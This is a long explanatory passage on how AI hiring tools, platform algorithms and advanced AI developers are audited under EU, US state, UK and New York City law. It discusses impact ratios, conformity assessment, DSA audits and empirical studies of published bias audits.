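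Under this proportionality test, the employer has to address the alternatives, whereas in the US the claimant does. Once an EU claimant has established facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that its practice was necessary. If nobody knows whether a less harmful tool would work equally well, an EU employer may fail to justify its tool, while a US claimant is likely to lose on that point. EU employers therefore have more reason to test alternatives before adopting a tool.

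EU law has no general equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In the *Seymour-Smith* case, two women challenged a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The EU's Court of Justice said in 1999 that this gap did not appear considerable, but that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for a long time. The House of Lords later found the disparity sufficient, but held that the government had justified the rule.

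Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that a developer cannot turn European discrimination case law into a single threshold and program a system to comply with it. Judges have to decide who is disadvantaged, whom to compare them with, how large a gap matters and what evidence is acceptable, and courts have answered these questions differently in different cases, often without detailed statistics. Wachter and colleagues consider this flexibility valuable because a fixed formula could miss new kinds of disadvantage.

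The best reply is that employers cannot wait for a judge to assess each tool. A vendor has to set limits before release, and if auditors measure nothing until the law is settled, applicants are unprotected in the meantime. Thresholds can prompt an investigation without deciding its outcome. Wachter and colleagues accept much of this and propose that auditors routinely report conditional demographic disparity. This measure compares a group's share of the rejected people with its share of the accepted people, overall and within relevant categories.

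In the hiring example, women are 54% of the rejected applicants and 46% of those the tool advanced. But in the version where the tool favours warehouse experience and ignores sex, the disparity disappears when applicants with and without experience are examined separately. Among those with experience, for instance, women are 37.5% of both the advanced and the rejected applicants. The court has to decide whether the employer may require that experience, which is a question of proportionality.

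### An audit as evidence in the DUO case

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gave more money to students who lived away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used a risk profile to help select students for checks on whether they really did. The profile gave higher scores to students who were younger, were in vocational education or lived close to their parents. It did not use ethnicity or migration background.

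After journalists reported that the accusations fell mostly on students with a migration background, the government commissioned the consultancy PwC to investigate. PwC found that DUO's process had selected these students more often. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, also studied the process, using aggregate figures from Statistics Netherlands because DUO did not record migration background. In March 2024, the government acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologised.

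The audits measured the disparity, but the finding that DUO had discriminated also depended on its failure to justify that disparity. An agency may be able to justify unequal selection rates if its criteria identify misuse well and a less harmful method would not suffice. DUO had not properly substantiated its criteria. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in November 2024 that the selection had been discriminatory and unlawful, and the government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students.

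### Data protection questions that output tests cannot answer

A tool with equal selection rates and high accuracy could still process applicants' data unlawfully. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a lawful basis to use personal data. Consent is often unsuitable in hiring, because an applicant who wants the job may not feel free to refuse. The employer must also limit the data to what its purpose requires. If the tool analysed applicants' social media posts, a test could show that this improved its predictions, but a regulator would still have to judge whether the improvement made the intrusion necessary.

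The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only on limited grounds, such as necessity for a contract, and with safeguards. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A vendor that only supplies the score can therefore be subject to the rule, even if the lender issues the rejection.

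In the March case, Recruiter 7 confirmed the rejection without opening the application form. An auditor could examine how often recruiters do this, how long they spend on each case and how often they overrule the tool. These findings would help a court decide whether human involvement was meaningful, but the impact ratio would be irrelevant to that question.

People also have a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. If the company claims that this would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must review the information and weigh the competing interests. The woman rejected in March could not learn how the tool had used her details from an audit report with average error rates.

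A Dutch court's decision on SyRI shows that a system can fail a legal test without anyone measuring its outputs. The government used SyRI to combine data from different agencies and identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 broad categories of data, including employment, housing, education and debts. The government did not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could use the information to evade detection.

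Civil society groups challenged the law, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives. The law had inadequate safeguards and was not transparent enough for outsiders to verify how the system worked. The court noted a risk of discrimination, because the authorities had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, but did not find that the system had discriminated.

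A confidential report showing high accuracy would not have removed these objections, because the people affected still could not have checked how the system used their data. An independent review with published findings might have provided some of the missing scrutiny, but the court would still have had to decide whether combining so much data was proportionate.

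## Audits that laws require, and what passing one means

The court in the SyRI case examined the system only after the government had used it. Some laws require an examination before a system is sold or once a year, while others regulate the examiners. These laws also give the result some legal effect. The table compares the main regimes.

| Regime | Who examines | Criterion | Result | Legal effect |
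|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, hiring tools | The provider | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems | Declaration of conformity | The provider may sell the tool in the EU |
| EU AI Act, some biometric systems | A notified body | The same requirements | Certificate | The provider may sign the declaration and sell the system |
| EU Digital Services Act | An audit firm that the platform hires | The platform's duties under the Act | Positive, positive with comments, or negative | The platform must respond to recommendations, and the Commission may investigate |
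| California's covered AI audits | A registered auditor, from 2029 | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Report to the auditee | In some cases, a court may treat the audit as relevant evidence |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor that the developer hires | The state's law on advanced AI | Report on whether the developer substantially complied | The developer publishes a summary, and state officials can see the report |

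None of these regimes requires an examiner to calculate an impact ratio, as New York City's law on hiring tools does.

### Who assesses a high-risk system under the AI Act

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 43, the type of system determines who carries out this conformity assessment.

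| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring tools, credit scores and most other uses listed in Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems, if such standards are missing or the provider has applied them only in part | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

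The vendor of the hiring tool would assess itself, which the Act calls internal control. The vendor checks that its quality management system complies with the Act and that the technical documentation shows the tool meets each requirement. It also checks that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs the declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods, and registers the tool in an EU database.

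Many of the requirements depend on the vendor's judgement. The tool must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the vendor must look for biases and take measures against them, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy or maximum gap between groups. A vendor whose tool had an impact ratio of 0.76 could sign the same declaration as one whose tool had 0.95, if it could defend its measures as appropriate.

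A notified body has more power to find problems. It examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, can ask for further tests or run its own, and can get access to the training data. If other ways of checking fail, it can also get access to the model. Its certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years.

A system must be assessed again after a substantial modification, whether the provider or a notified body does the assessment. But if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. An old declaration may therefore cover a system whose behaviour has changed since it was last tested.

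Passing the assessment gives the provider access to the market but does not protect it from later action. National authorities can demand the documentation and test the system. They can also require changes to a system that complies with the Act if they find that it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A declaration also does not settle a claim under discrimination or data protection law, where a court would apply the tests described in the previous section.

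### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A provider can show compliance more easily by following a harmonised standard. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these technical standards to support the Act, at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a provider following the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers.

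Like the starting presumption in an auditor's hypothesis test, this presumption holds until there is evidence against it. A provider that uses its own methods must show that they satisfy the Act, but an authority that doubts a provider using the standard must produce evidence against it. Suppose a standard required vendors to test for bias on representative applicants, and the hiring vendor did so and found a ratio of 0.84. An authority could still rebut the presumption by showing that the test left out cities where few women have warehouse experience and the ratio is 0.68.

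The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its reference. The standard is real progress for providers, but a vendor that follows it gains no presumption that a particular tool is accurate or treats men and women equally.

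The standards closer to those questions are unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is a draft that went out for comment in May. iTeh Standards' catalogue gives publication dates of 12 January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, and 30 May 2027 for the logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published standards from the responsible committee and 35 under development. The 18 include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, so that count overstates how ready the system is.

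To develop standards faster, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that a draft with a positive result in its public enquiry could skip the final formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. When a draft skips the vote, the committee addresses comments from the enquiry in the next version. A standard could therefore create a presumption of conformity before the committee has addressed objections to its content.

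The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, partly because the standards were late. In the recitals of its July 2026 amendment, the EU also cites member states' delays in setting up their authorities and conformity assessment frameworks.

Even the new start date for hiring tools, December 2027, leaves providers little time. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to publication in the Official Journal. If the logging standard appears on time and takes as long, providers will have about three months to use it before the rules apply to hiring tools. They can comply without it, since relying on the presumption of conformity is optional, but they will have to justify their own methods. The missing standards have a larger effect on biometric systems. If the rules applied today, the provider of such a system could not choose self-assessment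 and would need a notified body.

The amendment also narrows some assessments. An AI component in a product can count as high-risk because it performs a safety function. The recitals now tie that function to the purpose the provider intends, and they exclude components that only assist users, optimise performance or automate a task for convenience. The Commission can also limit the Act's requirements for a product if the product's own safety law gives equivalent protection. Someone reading a declaration for such a product would need to know which requirements still applied.

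### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an outside audit every year. Each platform chooses and pays its auditor, subject to rules on independence. For example, the fee cannot depend on the result, and a firm cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

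The auditor must reach a conclusion on each of the platform's duties, including those to limit illegal content, assess risks to society and explain its recommendations. Each conclusion requires reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels in ISAE 3000. The auditor can give one of three opinions.

| Opinion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied |
| Positive with comments | The platform complied, but the auditor criticises its benchmarks or recommends improvements that would not change the conclusion |
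| Negative | The platform did not comply |

A negative conclusion on even one duty makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that breached one minor duty can get the same overall opinion as one that breached twenty, so readers have to look at the separate conclusions to tell them apart. An auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence on a duty can decline to give an opinion, but must explain why.

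A platform that does not get a fully positive opinion has one month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. The Commission receives the report, but it can find that a very large platform broke the Act and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, whatever the auditor concluded. It imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million, on the platform X in December 2025.

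### What the first platform auditors checked

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four reports from the first round of audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The study looked at three duties that depend on how algorithms behave.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
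|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence on all the changes made during the period |
| Show no ads based on profiling to users who are minors "with reasonable certainty" | Reported checking the classification of minors, with no method or accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, so age checks went unexamined |
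| Do not target ads by profiling people's sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers cannot select such categories | Noted that contracts make advertisers responsible for the data they use | Tested whether software blocks ads with forbidden keywords |

The same duty led to very different tests. EY's check on Facebook could establish that a settings page worked, but not that changing a setting altered what people saw. On YouTube, EY looked at the recommendations themselves, which is better evidence. Solarova and colleagues object, however, that EY did not measure how large the effect was.

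The checks on advertising could all miss indirect targeting. Advertisers who cannot select "depression" as a category may still be able to reach many of the same people through permitted interests. To detect this, an auditor would have to study who receives the ads, as well as which options advertisers can choose or which words they can use.

The law gives auditors little guidance on these choices. Solarova and colleagues note that evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but that the law sets no specific thresholds. The Act also leaves terms such as "plain and intelligible language" undefined. Stricter rules would make reports easier to compare, although Solarova and colleagues concede that rigid rules could suit some platforms badly and soon become outdated.

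Solarova and colleagues see a pattern: auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence reached negative conclusions, while less well-supported claims led to positive ones. If so, the system rewards auditors for saying less about their methods. But the study covers only two audit firms, and KPMG acted properly if it withheld a positive conclusion when it lacked enough evidence. A greater concern is whether EY had enough evidence for its positive conclusions. The public reports cannot settle this, because further tests may be described in confidential annexes that the study could not access.

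The study also criticises the reports on Facebook and Instagram for being nearly identical. The similarity is weaker evidence of a poor audit, since Meta owns both platforms and may run them with some of the same systems and policies. An auditor could reasonably use the same procedures for both, but would still need evidence that each platform passed.

### Comparing the auditors with the Commission

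The Commission doubted how well both companies protect minors. In May 2024, it opened an investigation into Meta, partly because it suspected that Meta's age-verification tools were ineffective. EY nevertheless accepted users' stated ages as the test of "reasonable certainty" for the advertising rule. Both positions can be legally correct, because the advertising rule applies only to users the platform is reasonably certain are minors, while the general duty requires appropriate measures to protect minors. A 13-year-old who claims to be 19 could therefore see personalised ads without affecting the auditor's conclusion.

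In its audit of TikTok, KPMG gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors because the Commission's proceedings were under way. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations made TikTok addictive, in breach of the Act, and that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm these features could do, including to minors. TikTok rejected the findings, which are not a decision. Even so, the audit gave no opinion on the area where the regulator had the most serious concerns. KPMG's reason was understandable, but readers could not take the absence of a negative opinion on that duty as a good sign.

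### Testing platforms' algorithms directly

Solarova and colleagues argue that auditors relied on methods designed for accounts and office software. The auditors inspected documents, interviewed managers and checked controls at a single point in time. A control on a payment system usually works the same way a week later, but a recommender system keeps learning from its users. Even a platform's explanations can mislead an auditor. The paper cites research that found TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented.

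The paper proposes adding tests with simulated users, much like the field tests from which algorithmic auditing developed. It outlines a test of the ban on profiling minors for ads. The auditor creates one set of accounts for simulated users aged 14 to 17 and another for those aged 18 to 25, and assigns the same interests, such as gaming and fitness, across both sets. Each account first watches videos on its assigned interest, then uses the platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The auditor counts how many ads match the accounts' interests.

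This would track what the platform does over time, which none of the checks in the table above did for ads. But the proposed decision rule has a serious flaw. Under this rule, the platform would be found to profile minors unless they saw significantly fewer ads matching their interests than adults did. Suppose each group sees 20 ads, and 12 of the adults' ads and 8 of the minors' ads match their interests. The platform would fail because the difference is not statistically significant. With 2,000 ads per group and the same percentages, the difference would be significant and the platform would pass, although 40% of the minors' ads would still match their interests.

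A better test would compare minors' accounts with and without a history of watching gaming videos. Both groups should watch the same videos while the auditor counts the gaming ads, because a platform can place a gaming ad beside a gaming video without profiling anyone. If the accounts with a gaming history saw many more gaming ads, this would be good evidence that the platform was using that history.

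Even this test would cover only minors who give their real age. To learn whether the platform detects children who claim to be adults, the auditor would need accounts that behave convincingly like children's, which is difficult to simulate. Solarova and colleagues accept that simulated users behave artificially, cover a small part of what people do and need separate software for each platform. They also cite research showing that such audits are hard to replicate. They propose adding these tests to the existing audits, since simulated users also can't be used to examine a platform's security or complaints handling.

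### California's covered AI audits

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, but neither requires any organisation to have its AI audited. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state designates expert auditors, and AB 1405 regulates who may carry out certain audits.

Both laws concern a "covered AI audit". The enacted text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation has put in place for an AI system and that are necessary to comply with state law. A covered audit could, for instance, check whether the employer in the hiring example has a procedure for keeping its data for the required four years, and whether its staff follow it. A pass would be evidence that the procedure works, but it would not show whether the tool selects men and women at similar rates.

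A calculation of a tool's impact ratio might not be a covered audit. California's employment regulations make anti-bias testing relevant in court but do not strictly require it, so an employer could argue that its testing procedures are not "necessary for compliance".

In June, the bill defined a covered audit more broadly, as one that verifies whether an AI system itself complies with state law (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). The bill would also have set up a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for systems that go substantially further. The legislature removed the commission and its standards in August. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) still describes the new laws as a system for evaluating AI models for compliance with state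 law, which fits the June bill better than the final text.

### Designated organisations and registered auditors

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider, among other things, whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, employs people with enough technical expertise and manages its conflicts of interest. A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. It must report each year on its methods, its funding and any changes to its governance.

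Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A company could present its audit as evidence of care, and the person suing could reply that the audit never examined the fault that caused the harm.

AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must submit their operating procedures, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. They do not have to pass an examination, and the registry must state that registration is not a state endorsement, so registration identifies auditors without certifying their competence.

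The rules on independence are more demanding. An auditor cannot evaluate a system or control that it materially helped to design or run for the auditee. It also cannot assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, was employed by the auditee and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. People conducting an audit cannot seek a job with the auditee while it is going on, but they can take one as soon as it ends. An earlier version of the law would have made them wait a year. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and reporting by following their profession's standards.

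The most useful part of AB 1405 may be its rules on the audit report. The auditor must state the scope, the results and the evidence behind them, and describe the audit's limitations. These include anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. If the vendor refused to hand over its logs, for instance, an auditor reviewing the employer's record-keeping would have to report that. But the auditor gives the report to the auditee, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. An employer could advertise that it had passed without showing customers or applicants the limitations.

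Outside researchers who test only a system's outputs can probably continue without registering, because they do not assess internal controls. It is less clear whether a company's own staff must register. The registry is for auditors who work on behalf of others, but the ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit. The agency can adopt regulations and may have to settle this question before 2029.

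### Arguments over the California laws

Supporters argued that the state needed to build the auditing profession before relying on it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the Assembly committee that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI. The committee's analysis noted that California had repeatedly removed audit requirements from AI bills, and similarly suggested that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, by what standards and with what independence.

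AB 1405 now sets rules on independence, but the case for SB 813 weakened somewhat in August. The Alliance had praised SB 813 because a standing commission would write and update safety standards for independent auditors to apply. Under the final law, the agency considers existing standards when it decides whom to designate, and no commission writes new ones for AI systems. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards only where suitable ones exist.

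The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, opposed both bills. Its members include Workday and OpenAI, which could be audited, and EY, which sells audits. In a statement, BSA (2026) accused the legislature of putting "the cart before the horse" by regulating auditors before the necessary standards existed. In its letter on SB 813, BSA (2026) added that California had not decided which uses of AI need an outside audit or what that audit should evaluate.

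BSA also warned that a state designation can make an auditor seem credible to customers, courts and the public. The law does not require applicants to have minimum experience, outside accreditation or independently validated methods, although the agency could add these conditions to its criteria. The objection is strong because the law's statement that the state endorses no AI system will appear on the agency's website, while a designated auditor's clients are more likely to see the designation in the auditor's marketing.

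The letter's argument about lawsuits is also partly right. SB 813 gives legal weight to audits under "identified" standards but sets out no process for deciding which standards count. BSA fears that companies will feel obliged to buy audits as protection. Under the law, failing to follow a standard does not by itself create liability, but the law does not stop a claimant from mentioning that a company chose not to have an audit.

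BSA would prefer companies to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own high-risk systems. This would probably cost less and could start sooner, but companies would be judging their own work. In an earlier letter, BSA (2025) objected that AI auditing lacked a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct. AB 1405 partly creates one, so this objection is weaker against the final law. The complaint about missing audit standards still applies.

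California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The law firm counts California as the third state with a state-recognised framework for AI auditing, after Connecticut and Virginia. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as the first in the nation.

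### Illinois, Colorado and the United Kingdom

Illinois requires audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under SB 315, signed in July 2026, these developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and any material deviations. State officials can see the full report, and the public gets a high-level summary.

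The developer writes much of the standard that this audit applies. If its framework promises a certain safety test before each release, the auditor can check that the test took place. But a developer whose framework sets a lenient threshold might follow it and pass while its model remains dangerous. Readers of the summary therefore need to read the framework too.

Colorado does not require an independent audit. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required organisations using high-risk systems to carry out yearly impact assessments, but the legislature postponed the law and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027. It gives people notice of automated decision-making, an explanation of adverse decisions, and opportunities to correct their data and ask for human review. These rights could help the woman rejected in March more than an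 audit would, because correcting her record would have lifted her score above the cut-off.

The United Kingdom has no general law requiring AI audits. The government is instead trying to develop a voluntary market through its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, which includes an £11 million innovation fund and a group of experts to draft a code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession. A vendor can buy assurance and show it to customers, but passing gives the vendor no special legal status. Regulators also keep their existing powers. For example, the ICO's audits of recruitment tools were voluntary, but the ICO can also serve a notice that compels an organisation to allow an examination of how it handles personal data.

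## New York City's bias audits in practice

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants for jobs in the city unless an independent auditor has calculated the tool's impact ratios within the past year and the employer has published them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. New York was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Researchers have since collected the published audits and the state has examined the city's enforcement, so the law is the best-documented test of a mandatory fairness audit.

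### Which tools count

The law covers tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A computer must also have at least partly determined the tool's inputs and their weights, so the law does not cover a points formula written entirely by people.

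In the hiring example, the employer invites everyone above the cut-off, so the law would cover its tool. It would not cover the same tool if recruiters gave the score and the application form equal weight. The law covers early screening even if a person makes the final choice, but not searches of a résumé bank for people who have not applied.

Employers must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. They must also explain how to request an alternative process, but the rules expressly do not require them to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this requirement by describing a right to opt out.

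### What the auditor calculates

The calculation depends on whether the tool selects applicants or scores them.

| Type of tool | Rate for each group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Selects applicants or sorts them into classes | Share of the group selected or placed in the class | Group's rate / highest group's rate |
| Scores applicants | Share of the group scoring above the median of all applicants | Group's rate / highest group's rate |

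The auditor compares men with women, seven racial and ethnic groups with one another, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. Each tool can therefore have up to 23 ratios. The law does not require ratios for age or disability.

Some groups are very small. In an example in the city's rules, a tool screens 2,571 applicants, of whom 17 are Native American or Alaska Native women. It selects seven of them, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules do not require a margin of error, but they let the auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give that group's size and selection rate.

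The calculation for scoring tools has a different weakness: it compares how many people in each group score above the median, but few employers interview exactly the top half of their applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 150 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.33. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that the measure cannot reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They make the same objection to the city's earlier proposal, which compared groups' average scores. The median is practical, though, because an auditor can calculate it without knowing each employer's cut-off.

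### Pooled data and test data

Audits normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real applicants. An auditor may pool records from several employers, even if they aren't hiring for similar jobs. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data, but the rules set no minimum contribution.

Pooling records from several employers can hide one employer's results. In the example of the city where few women have warehouse experience, the hiring tool advanced 500 of 1,000 men and 340 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.68. If the auditor adds records from other employers, where the tool advanced 12,000 of 24,000 men and 11,400 of 24,000 women, the pooled ratio is 0.94, and the warehouse employer can publish that figure.

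If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data from any other source. DCWP has not defined statistical significance for this purpose or set requirements for the test data, but it forbids auditors to infer applicants' sex or ethnicity, for example from their names. The ban avoids the errors that the ICO found in inferred data, but an employer that never asks applicants for these details may therefore be able to use an audit based on invented ones.

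### No pass mark

New York City's bias audit law allows an employer to publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. According to the city's guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results", and employers should look to federal, state and city discrimination law to decide whether they need to act. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

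In another example in the rules, an employer uses a tool to score applicants for "culture fit". Twelve of 16 Hispanic men score above the median, compared with three of 12 Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. The example presents this as a properly conducted audit despite the low ratio. Complying with Local Law 144 therefore shows that somebody calculated and published the ratios, but does not show whether they were good.

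### What the published audits contain

The city keeps no central collection of audits, so researchers have had to search employers' websites. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports by 11 auditors. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of position. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but the law does not cover all such software, so the gap between these figures does not measure non-compliance.

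| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Used historical data | 75% of reports |
| Used test data | 16% of reports |
| Type of data unclear | 9% of reports |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits |
| Sex or race missing for some applicants | 83% of audits |
| Date of the tool's first use not found | 86% of audits |
| Job or position not found | 62% of audits |

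Some of the test data had no clear connection to real hiring. In at least one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores usually produce similar rates for every large group, whatever the tool does. Another audit used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

It was hard to tell when an audit pooled data from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers, which they call "silent duplicates". Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the screening company HireVue probably included results from the same underlying analyses. The rules allow pooling, but a reader often cannot tell how much of an employer's own data went into its audit. Because some results are duplicated, the 116 audits are not all independent evidence.

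All the ratios below 0.8 came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with such a ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The other 59% showed no clear pattern. As these comparisons often involve small groups, chance probably explains some of the low ratios, but the audits can't show how many.

A ratio above 1 should be impossible, because the rules require dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Such ratios appeared in over half the audits because auditors chose the comparison group in other ways. One auditor seems to have used the highest rate among groups that made up more than 2% of the data. For two tools, which checked applicants for plagiarism or analysed their images, being selected was the bad outcome, so a higher ratio was worse for a group.

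Following a tool over time was difficult too. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some new reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the old ones. Employers and auditors sometimes posted a new report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results for anyone who had not saved a copy. Without version numbers, a reader could not tell whether a change in the ratios came from the tool or from the applicants.

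### Recalculating the ratios with missing data

Auditors must state how many applicants they left out because their sex or race was unknown. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered those whose details were known. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds like those described earlier for the 500 applicants who did not state their sex. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s advanced, and x applicants have no recorded group, then

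s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

A group's rate is lowest if everyone with missing details belongs to it and none of them advanced, and highest if they all belong to it and all advanced. Dividing these two limits by the highest rate reported for any group gives a range for the impact ratio.

The city's example with 2,571 applicants also has 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. The formula gives the following ranges.

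| Group | Known applicants | Reported ratio | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,181 | 0.98 | 0.81 to 1.17 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 0.85 | 0.12 to 1.78 |

Missing data matters much less for the women, because they greatly outnumber the people whose details are missing. For the smaller group, the reported ratio provides almost no information about the true one.

In the published audits that disclosed the amount of missing data, most ratios were above 0.8, but 70% could have been below it under these extreme assumptions. The researchers accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they were split between groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8. These figures show how many of the ratios above 0.8 depend on applicants the auditor did not count. They do not estimate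 how many tools breached the four-fifths rule, which is only a rule of thumb. Auditors could narrow the ranges by reporting how many of the applicants with missing details advanced, which the law does not require.

### Null compliance

In a late 2023 study by Wright and colleagues, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14, or about 5%, had posted an audit.

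The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer might have no automated tool, or might have decided that its tool does not "substantially assist" its decisions. It might also have hidden an audit, or posted one where the students did not look. Nobody outside the company can tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit is not evidence of either compliance or a violation. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

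Removing duplicates from the 18 reports left 13, with 386 impact ratios. The paper reports that 96% of the ratios exceeded 0.8, although its count of nine below the threshold implies almost 98%. Another study found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference arises because that study counted audits rather than individual ratios. If each audit had 23 ratios, and each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would have at least one below it.

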